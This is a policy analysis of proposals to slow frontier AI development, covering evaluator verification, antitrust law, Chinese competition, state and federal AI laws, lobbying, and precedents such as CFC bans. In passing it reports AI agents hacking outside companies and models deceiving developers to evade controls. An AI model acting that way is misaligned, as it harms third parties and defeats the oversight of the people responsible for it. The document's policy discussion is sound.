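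Developers could keep an agreement without revealing their secrets to each other. An evaluator could tell rivals whether Anthropic is within the agreed limit without explaining how Anthropic's models work, so rivals wouldn't need to see the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. Anthropic must have no power to edit the evaluator's answer, and the limit must be precise enough for the evaluator to answer yes or no.

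Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government backs them with serious penalties. METR can report that a company has broken its word, but it cannot fine the company or close it. The comparison is still useful because it separates reporting violations from penalizing them, which different people can do. Evaluators could give the facts to a government, or to rival companies, that had the means to respond.

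### How much a breach gains before anyone responds

Suppose three equally advanced developers agree to work at half speed, and one secretly returns to full speed. If its rivals find out after six months and speed up too, it keeps a lead of about three months. Given the strength of competition Gan assumes, its chance of winning the market rises from 33.3 to 38.5 percent. If the rivals find out after one month, its lead is about two weeks and its chance is 34.2 percent.

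If the prize is a hypothetical $1 trillion, cheating on an agreement is worth about $52 billion when detection takes six months and about $8 billion when it takes one month. These figures leave out the danger that cheating adds, which gives even a selfish company some reason not to cheat. To deter cheating, a penalty would have to match the gain, or be twice the gain if the company had only a 50% chance of paying it. Faster detection is therefore more valuable than it may seem, because it lowers the necessary penalty to an amount that a court might impose and a company could pay.

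The accord has no such penalty, and its signatories can only threaten to stop keeping their own promises. That threat can sustain a slow pace in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but it is crude because carrying it out restarts the race for everyone. Companies could instead deposit money that they would lose if an evaluator found a breach. This contract would be easier to enforce, but it would also give prosecutors strong evidence of the agreement.

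### Why competition law may forbid a pact

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se and consider no justification for them. An agreement to limit output is a standard example, and a joint pause is in form an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

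The legal risk grows with the strength of the commitment. Felstead considers several versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement to prosecute, but the others have little assurance that it will pause. If each signs a separate contract with a common auditor, the companies have a better defence, although one company's failed test still holds back another's products. A formal pact among them carries the greatest risk. Commitments, notices to rivals, inspections and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but each also helps to prove that an agreement exists.

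Safety may not be an accepted defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who have no dealings with the companies. But a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and suits by state attorneys general, which a friendly federal government cannot stop.

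The accord itself carries this risk too. Its signatories promised to "meet regularly to establish standards", and Gan cites a law firm's warning that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns. White House support does not make them lawful. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies would have gained no immunity even if officials had tacitly approved their scheme to raise prices.

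The effects of antitrust law already reach well beyond pauses. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, have not even discussed how to counter Chinese companies' copying of their models. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, blamed antitrust concerns. Similarly, several companies might want to give the government 90 days instead of 30 to examine a new model but hesitate to act alone, and their lawyers might forbid them to agree on the longer period.

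Governments have three ways to deal with this, and the quickest is guidance. An earlier article in Lawfare suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could announce that they will judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. The two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024 and have been consulting on a replacement. But guidance would not stop private plaintiffs or states from suing.

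A legislature can also grant a limited exemption from competition law. A bipartisan bill introduced in July would protect companies that coordinate a delay to reduce listed dangers, such as AI that people can no longer oversee or switch off. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department first and prove that they acted in good faith and solely for that purpose. A Just Security article by people at the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors, cites an encouraging precedent. In April 2014 the antitrust agencies declared that competition law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyberattacks, and 20 months later Congress wrote this into law.

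The third way is to require the slowdown by law. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, so the antitrust problem largely disappears. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution and, as of June, the least likely in the near term.

Companies could use an exemption from competition law to present a cartel as a safety measure. Gan's model supports treating an agreement on the pace of research differently from one on prices, but it omits prices and demand, so it cannot show that an exemption would be harmless. Without an exemption, a company that does not want to slow down can use the law as an excuse. Just Security concedes that competition and personal rivalries may also prevent the companies from cooperating. Legislators created this legal obstacle and can remove it, so it supports the futility view less than a technical barrier to verification would.

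### Chinese developers and models anyone can download

An agreement among American companies would leave out their Chinese rivals. According to Meserole, US models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and now lead by 4 to 6. He attributes part of the change to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger one's answers. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, has said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop its Kimi K3 model.

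Chinese developers often release open-weight models. Once customers have downloaded such a model, its developer cannot withdraw it, even under a later agreement, and anyone who has it can cheaply remove its training to refuse dangerous requests. The UK's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind closed ones in hacking skills in 2025, and 4 to 7 months behind by mid-2026.

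American businesses are already using these models. In a November report, the Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They called the trend a security risk and warned that replacing the models would take years. If American developers agree to a slowdown and hold back their next models, some customers will find that a free one is good enough, and the money will go to companies outside the agreement.

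### How much time a lead can buy

If leading developers slow down only until their rivals catch up, and those rivals advance independently, the slowdown can delay the frontier by no more than the developers' lead. Suppose American developers are five months ahead and agree to work at half speed, while their Chinese rivals carry on as before. The rivals catch up after ten months. By then the Americans have made five months' worth of progress, so the frontier is five months behind where it would have been. A gentler slowdown would last longer and a full pause would end sooner, but either would also delay the frontier by five months.

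By Meserole's figures, the companies can therefore gain four to six months, well short of the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. The old lead of 12 to 18 months would have allowed at least a year.

If a company outside the agreement makes progress mainly by copying American models, it cannot overtake them, and it slows down when American developers do. Those developers could then stay at a slow pace for as long as they liked. Chinese companies probably depend on copying only in part, since they also do original research and have their own chips and engineers. The share of their progress that comes from copying may matter more to the case for pacing than the exact size of the American lead, but the public evidence does not settle how large that share is.

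If copying matters a lot, developers can also protect their lead by initially releasing new models only to trusted customers. But one company's restrictions achieve little if rivals release similar models that Chinese developers can copy instead. Companies would have to restrict access together, which again could look like an agreement to limit output.

On China, Amodei argues that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to hold China back, such as controls on advanced chips. Mowshowitz, who disagrees with him about much else, accepts this. The argument depends heavily on the chip controls, because without them the only time available for precautions is what remains of a short lead.

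### When a lead is never large enough

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has asserted rather than shown that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He asks which capabilities the lead concerns, how large it has to be and how long it has to last. He also doubts that a slightly better model would lead to military domination, because military power also depends heavily on factories, energy, alliances and logistics.

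These questions matter to pacing because an undefined lead can justify racing indefinitely. If the lead shrinks, the country must hurry to restore it. If it grows, hurrying seems to be working, and a rival that feels threatened will try harder, so the country still has no reason to slow down. A government could avoid this by setting a figure in advance, for example by promising that its companies will slow down whenever they are more than six months ahead. It would then need a reliable way to measure the lead, and it would have to keep the promise once the companies reached that figure.

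Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength. Amodei himself fears that advanced AI could escape human control, yet he wants democracies to have it first. The objection does not refute Amodei, who could reply that a careful developer has a better chance of keeping control than a careless one. But that reply works only if the leader uses its lead to be careful.

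### Talking to China

An agreement that included China would make the size of the lead much less important. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei welcomed the channel in his November essay. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that after another meeting that month, Trump said he and President Xi agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. She also reports that China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

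An incident channel between governments can prevent each side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, and it may give both some practice in sharing bad news. It does not limit how fast either side develops AI or let them inspect each other's data centres. Because each government chooses what to disclose, the channel cannot replace verification.

Beijing also has reason to be wary of the American proposals. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China while "holding the line on export controls". Chinese officials may see this as a request to slow down while the United States keeps restricting China's supply of chips. An agreement that froze the gap between the two countries would benefit the leading country more. The United States could offer to relax some controls in return for inspections, but that would give up part of the advantage that Amodei relies on.

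### Whose position would a slower race protect?

The same suspicion arises inside the United States. Karpf observes that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. Before its share sale, the company was describing a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf argues that even if Amodei's concern is genuine, his moral concerns and financial interests cannot be reconciled, so the public should not rely on the industry to restrain itself.

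The form of a limit affects who benefits from it. In Gan's model, a developer that is a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the market. A rule that delays all three by the same amount leaves that chance unchanged. If the rule instead holds everyone at a set level of capability until safety research catches up, the rivals have time to reach that level too, and the leader's chance falls towards one third. A leader that cared only about its position would support equal delays and oppose a common ceiling. A leader worried mainly about safety should be willing to accept either, provided the ceiling did not weaken anyone's precautions.

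Anthropic's record on tests of this kind is mixed. It admitted evaluators before any rival had to and delayed a training run, but it did not delay its share sale. Amodei also wants any federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and he opposes weakening existing liability rules. A company that wanted only to protect itself would more likely ask for a single national standard and immunity for those who met it. But large companies can afford to comply with many different state laws, and small ones may not be able to.

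OpenAI's support is harder to explain as self-protection. If Karpf is right that Anthropic is beating it, equal delays would reduce OpenAI's chances of catching up before the decisive systems arrive. That would make its endorsement more credible, but OpenAI gave up nothing by making it. People with no lead to protect are also asking for a slowdown. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports the launch of Team Human, a public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down.

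A slowdown can be a good idea even if the leading company wants it for selfish reasons, since a rule can protect both the public and that company. The motive matters when someone has to decide how much improvement triggers a waiting period, which companies are exempt and who chooses the evaluators. The companies know the most about these details and have the most to gain from setting them badly, so Karpf wants regulators who can impose real penalties to settle them.

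## Binding law and the money spent to shape it

A developer that breaks the White House Accord risks little besides its reputation. A law can add a penalty, but the penalty has to be large enough to deter a company that takes in $17 billion a quarter. Companies can also spend money to keep penalties small.

### When a breach stops paying

A company that cares only about money breaks a rule if it expects to gain more than it loses. Let G be the gain, F the fine, and q the chance that a regulator detects the breach and collects the fine. The breach stops paying once

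qF > G

Suppose a law requires three months of safety work before a release, and Anthropic considers skipping it. By the earlier estimate, a three-month delay costs the company about $8 billion in revenue, so each day it saves is worth about $87 million. (This overstates the gain, because serving the extra customers also costs money.)

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, caps fines at $1 million per violation. The European Union's AI Act caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Regulators apply the percentage to the previous financial year's turnover, which favours a company that is growing fast. The last row of the table assumes that Anthropic had revenue of $1.4 billion in every quarter of 2025, as it did in the third.

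| Maximum fine | Amount | Time Anthropic needs to take in that much | Delay that would cost as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 8 minutes | 17 minutes |
| AI Act, 3% of turnover at the latest quarter's rate | $2.04 billion | 11 days | 23 days |
| AI Act, 3% of assumed 2025 turnover | $168 million | 22 hours | 2 days |

Under SB 53, skipping the work would be profitable even if detection were certain, because California would have to prove 8,000 separate violations to take away the whole gain. The larger European fine would deter a company from skipping up to 23 days of work if detection were certain, or about 12 days if it were 50% likely. A company that gets caught may also lose customers and staff or be successfully sued, so the total deterrent is stronger than the fine alone. But neither fine comes close to offsetting the gain from avoiding a delay of several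 months.

A regulator that can block a release can take away the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose a blocked company has to do the three months of work and releases its model two months later than if it had complied from the start. The company then gains $8 billion by breaking the rule if the regulator misses the breach, and loses $5.3 billion if the regulator blocks the release. The expected gain and loss are equal when the chance of a block is 60 percent, and any higher chance deters the breach without a fine. With the same 60 percent chance of detection, a fine would have to exceed $13.3 billion to deter the breach, more than six times the larger European figure.

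A company that is blocked from releasing a model can still use it internally, including to build the next one. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's business plan assumes that the race is mainly about using AI to improve AI. If that assumption is right, blocking releases reduces a developer's revenue more than it slows its progress.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. They are strictest for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations has this risk. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. The European Commission can require a developer to reduce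 a risk, and can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), relies mainly on disclosure. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each of these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

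SB 53's main innovation is that a large developer can be fined for failing to follow its own framework, which gives a formerly voluntary promise some legal force. The law does not require any particular test or level of safety, and a developer may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A rewrite like Anthropic's of February 2026, which the company published and explained, would meet that condition. The threat of fines also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, since violations of a vague promise are hard to prove.

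Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the definition of an incident is narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls counts only if it happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI therefore might not have had to report its agents' hacking of outside companies in the summer of 2026, which caused little damage.

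New York passed its own law, the RAISE Act, in 2025, and its duties begin on January 1, 2027. Illinois followed in 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The table compares the two larger states with the EU.

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
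| Testing | Compulsory | Developer describes its own tests | Developer describes its own tests |
| Incident reports | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours |
| Power to halt a model | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeated violations |

Enforcement has hardly begun. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. In November 2025 the Commission also proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, by up to 16 months. The proposal left the main duties of frontier developers in place, but it showed that a law's requirements can be delayed after it passes.

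In California, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework did not require them for that model. Such disputes are to be expected when companies write the rules they must follow. Only the state's Attorney General can take such a case to court. The public will get its first official summary of reported incidents in 2027, with the companies' names removed. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in applying its law to matter for AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

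### How a stricter bill became SB 53

California's legislature passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the bill also included annual audits by independent assessors, incident reports within 72 hours, and fines of up to 10 percent of a model's computing cost, rising to 30 percent for later violations. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the first fine could have reached $100 million, a hundred times SB 53's maximum. But Anthropic currently takes in that much revenue in about 13 hours, so the bill's duties and the possibility of a court order would have mattered more than its fines.

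OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic first asked for changes, then wrote that the benefits of the amended version probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. Industry pressure and Newsom's own reasons both favored a veto, so the outcome is not evidence of which one decided it.

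A year later to the day, he signed SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the first law of its kind in the country. That bill had also shrunk on its way through the legislature. An analysis for the California Legislature lists the changes, which include:

- a maximum fine of $1 million instead of $10 million
- a narrower definition of several kinds of incident, limited to those that actually cause harm
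- no public disclosure of risk assessments for models that a company uses only internally
- no whistleblower protection for contractors

The smaller fine probably made little difference, because Anthropic takes in $10 million in about 80 minutes. The narrower reporting rules may matter more, because they give outsiders less information. By the deterrence formula, a law with low fines can still work if it exposes enough breaches for customers, courts and voters to punish. SB 53 kept its protection for employees who assess or manage serious risks and tell the state about a danger, which makes breaches more likely to be detected.

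Proponents of the futility view can cite this history as an example of industry pressure weakening a law. But in November 2026, a report commissioned by Newsom, who had vetoed the stricter bill two years earlier, called for the state to have the power to order emergency shutdowns and to "cap" recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains its own more powerful successors. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, said he would work with the legislature from January to put the report's recommendations into effect (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). The shutdown power would go further than anything in SB 53. However, these are still only recommendations, and SB 53 itself began as a stronger proposal.

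### Attempts to override the states

A company that cannot stop a state law can ask Congress to preempt it by passing a federal law that displaces state laws on the same subject. Developers have a respectable argument for preemption, since complying with fifty sets of rules is costly. But if the federal law is weaker than the state laws it replaces, the public loses protection.

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the main contest over state regulation stayed in Congress.

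In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the override focused on state laws that specifically regulate model development. In exchange, independent organisations licensed by the government would audit developers. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported fines of $1 million per violation, the same as in SB 53, and an objection from the technology industry group NetChoice that the audits would endanger trade secrets.

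Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged this the best federal framework proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it did more harm than good because it overrode state law so broadly. In July the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill based on part of the framework, and narrowed the override to new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, the bill generally preserved states' authority over how people deploy and use AI.

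In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a separate draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state laws. Two days after that report, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media asked the Senate for safety standards set by the government instead of the companies, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that week that Congress had reached no consensus and the president still opposed regulation.

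By December, the three leading proposals in Congress all left stronger state laws in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The shift took about six months and went against what much of the industry had wanted.

### What the campaign money bought

Companies have a strong reason to spend on elections. If a rule would cost a developer $8 billion, a $100 million campaign pays for itself if it makes the rule 1.25 percentage points less likely to pass. Each person the rule would protect has much less at stake, so these people seldom organise on the same scale.

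The best-known industry group is Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. It launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that it had spent only $28.4 million by mid-October 2026. The PAC reported no new donations in the third quarter. Conway's spokesman said that Conway regretted giving, and Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI's staff objected. The staff seem to have stopped Brockman from funding a campaign against regulation, although they could not make the company slow down.

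Leading the Future spent $8.2 million, more than a quarter of its total, to defeat Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Bores lost the Democratic primary, but the industry gained little in that seat because the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The spending may still have deterred other legislators, who could see that sponsoring such a law might draw similar opposition. Nobody can know how many bills it prevented or whether it decided the race.

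Groups that favour regulation also spent heavily. The table gives the sums that Hashim and Irwin reported in October, which do not cover the whole campaign.

| Group | Position | Money reported by mid-October |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against strict regulation | $28.4 million spent; over $20 million left, including affiliates |
| Tomorrow Together | For safety rules | $4 million in announced spending |
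| Public First | For safety rules; backed by Anthropic | A further $3 million to a group supporting Scott Wiener |
| Guardrails Alliance | For safety rules | $1.65 million in new donations; $1.2 million spent against Leading the Future's candidates |

Wiener, a California state senator, wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and was running for the House of Representatives. Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First's campaign arm in February, and employees of both Anthropic and OpenAI also gave to safety groups. Capital was therefore on both sides, which weakens the simple version of the futility view, in which money is always spent against restraint. However, one of the largest funders of the safety campaign is a company that the new laws would regulate.

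Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November. The newsletter Transformer, which openly favours regulation, judged that the industry's groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well. Before the vote, Hashim and Irwin had noted that Leading the Future's latest spending, about $4.65 million in a month, went mostly to uncompetitive races. Some of it even supported a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. A group that backs safe seats can have many winners without changing any result, so a count of wins and losses is weak evidence of either side's influence.

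Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, accept that people did not vote on AI alone in the elections, but think it touched on issues that decided votes, such as the economy and anger at corruption. They expect the Democrats' victory to divide the party, because very different kinds of Democrats won. Technology shares fell after the result on fears that the new Congress would slow the building of data centres, which suggests that shareholders do not regard regulation as futile.

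### Three federal proposals

The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ mainly in how much control they would give the regulator before a model is finished. The table draws on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| Proposal | Would it limit speed? | Could it block a release? | Would it assign liability? |
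|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | No general limit | Yes, if a model is dangerous | No comparable scheme |
| MONITOR Act | Only through the wait for approval | Yes, because each release needs approval | No comparable scheme |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Yes, if the regulator uses its power | Yes, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous | Yes, for a model's unintended actions against others |

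Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Private verification organisations would evaluate the models. It also adds recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk, which gives the regulator a reason to examine a company's internal research as well as its products.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If the government only has the power to block a dangerous model, it has to act before the model goes on sale, so a slow or timid regulator favours the developer. Licensing requires the developer to get approval first, so uncertainty or a slow regulator delays the release. The developer can still train its next model in the meantime, unless the licence covers training too.

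The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a common rule on the pace of AI development. The draft would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require developers to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to their research. The center could also require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use as well as before release, closing the gap left by rules that can block only releases.

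The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. People hacked by an AI agent would not have to rely only on ordinary negligence law, but they still could not collect more than the developer and its insurers have.

Timing may be the draft's main weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect 18 months after passage. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most of it would not apply until mid-2028. In Gan's example of a race at full speed, the whole takeoff lasts 18 months. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, puts the chance of superintelligence within one year at about one third on the current path. If it came that soon, the emergency power might be the only part of the law to take effect in time.

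None of the three proposals is law. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft, and its sponsors were still asking experts for comments when they published an outline in November. One sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, is a Republican, which makes the draft the only bipartisan proposal of the three. Obernolte has not formally joined the new FRONTIER Act.

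The current Congress ends in early January, and any bill it has not passed will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to start again in the new one. A final bill will then need either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. In October, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that some Democrats worried Republicans might use their last weeks in control to pass a bill of their own choosing.

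### Who writes the rules

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains enough influence over its regulators or its laws to make them serve the industry instead of the public. One accusation against AI companies is that they will keep the rules weak. Another is that the leading companies want strict rules because they can afford to comply and the burden will hold back smaller rivals.

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress gives the first accusation some support. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Developers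 could pay their own evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the results, and the bill would override some state laws.

These figures resemble those in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which determines the dangers a company must plan for and disclose. In Anthropic's draft, they would instead determine when the government may act, and the word "imminent" could rule out action against a danger that is serious but months away. In the earlier example, a 60 percent chance of a block was enough to deter a breach. If the draft's threshold reduced that chance to 10 percent, skipping the safety work would yield an expected gain of about $6.7 billion.

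*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act as it then stood and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic answered that the bill contained "sensible policies" it had promoted since June. But the draft, as reported, was narrower than what Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had asked for. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared AI to aircraft and wanted the government to be able to block models over four kinds of risk. The reported test for blocking a model left out the fourth, automated research that could accelerate the other three.

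In November, critics who otherwise disagree about AI, including Dan Hendrycks and the psychologist Steven Pinker, signed a statement accusing Anthropic of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation". Hendrycks added that several AI safety groups had privately agreed with it but feared losing relationships or future funding if they signed. If he is right, money can weaken the groups meant to point out weak bills. His evidence is private conversations, so outsiders cannot check how common this fear is.

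The accusation that incumbents want strict rules fits existing laws less well. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, so a start-up competing with Anthropic is exempt from them. A licensing system could favor incumbents, because a small company may find it harder to pay for evaluations and wait for approval.

Incumbents can also have a reason that serves the public for wanting rules that bind their rivals, since in Gan's model every developer is better off when all move at the same pace. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff welcomed the companies' calls for regulation and wanted to require all of them to have independent monitors inside. Legislators who rejected every rule that a leading company supported would also reject the ones that could end the race.

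Anthropic's record fits both interpretations. It supported the transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, which required little change from it because it already published most of what they require. Its October draft would have limited the government's power to block its products. Six weeks later, Amodei's essay called for embedded evaluators and legal limits on speed, which would constrain Anthropic at least as much as its rivals. The company may have changed its position because of the criticism or because its research was accelerating, or it may prefer strong principles in public and weaker wording in a bill. The text it supports in the new Congress will be better evidence of its position than the draft or the essay.

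Letting states go further than Congress makes it harder for companies to capture regulation, whatever their motives. If a federal law sets only a minimum, an industry that weakens it in Congress still has to win in California and New York. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes the SAFE AI Act as this kind of minimum, "a floor – not a ceiling." California's planned shutdown power would survive under such a law, but a federal override like the one in the June draft could remove it before anyone uses it.

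## Evidence that would tell the two views apart

None of the three federal proposals is law, so nobody has yet seen frontier developers work under a binding limit on speed. Governments have limited other profitable technologies, and five questions help compare those cases with AI: how much profit was at stake, whether substitutes existed, how many producers there were, how easily outsiders could check compliance, and how visible the harm was.

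### Four technologies that governments restricted

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, advertised the next year that it would stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In early 1988 three US senators asked DuPont to keep its promise, and it refused. Weeks later, a panel organised by NASA reported that ozone was thinning over the Northern Hemisphere as well, and DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. By then most of the main producing countries had signed the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which required them to halve their use of CFCs. DuPont could therefore stop without losing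 its customers to rivals that made the same gases.

The prospect of regulation helped to produce a substitute for CFCs. DuPont had cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986 as limits approached. The existence of a substitute is therefore a weak reason to dismiss the CFC precedent. A better reason for caution is that CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's sales, whereas AI models are almost the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic.

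Some producers later cheated. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions soon fell again. The ozone layer takes decades to recover, so a delay of five or six years in detecting the violation was tolerable, but detection that slow would be useless for enforcing a limit on AI if a takeoff lasts 18 months, as in Gan's example.

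Much less money has been at stake in human reproductive cloning. After scientists in Scotland announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned the cloning of people, and nobody has credibly shown that a cloned baby exists. Dolly was the only live birth from 277 attempts, so no company had a working product to give up. The restraint on germline editing, which changes an embryo's genes in a way that its descendants inherit, has had one well-known breach. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, and a court sent him to prison for three years. Outsiders learned of it only after the births. Most couples who want to avoid passing on a disease can have their embryos screened instead, which has kept demand for editing low. The restraint may soon be harder to maintain, since American start-ups began raising money for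 research on embryo editing in 2025.

Leaded petrol is the least encouraging of the four. Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in 1923 to make engines run smoothly. Five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey refinery the next year, but sales resumed after a brief suspension. American regulators ordered large cuts only in 1973, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed. Americans' average blood lead level fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. In 2010 Innospec, by then the main maker of the additive, pleaded guilty to charges that included bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to keep buying it. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

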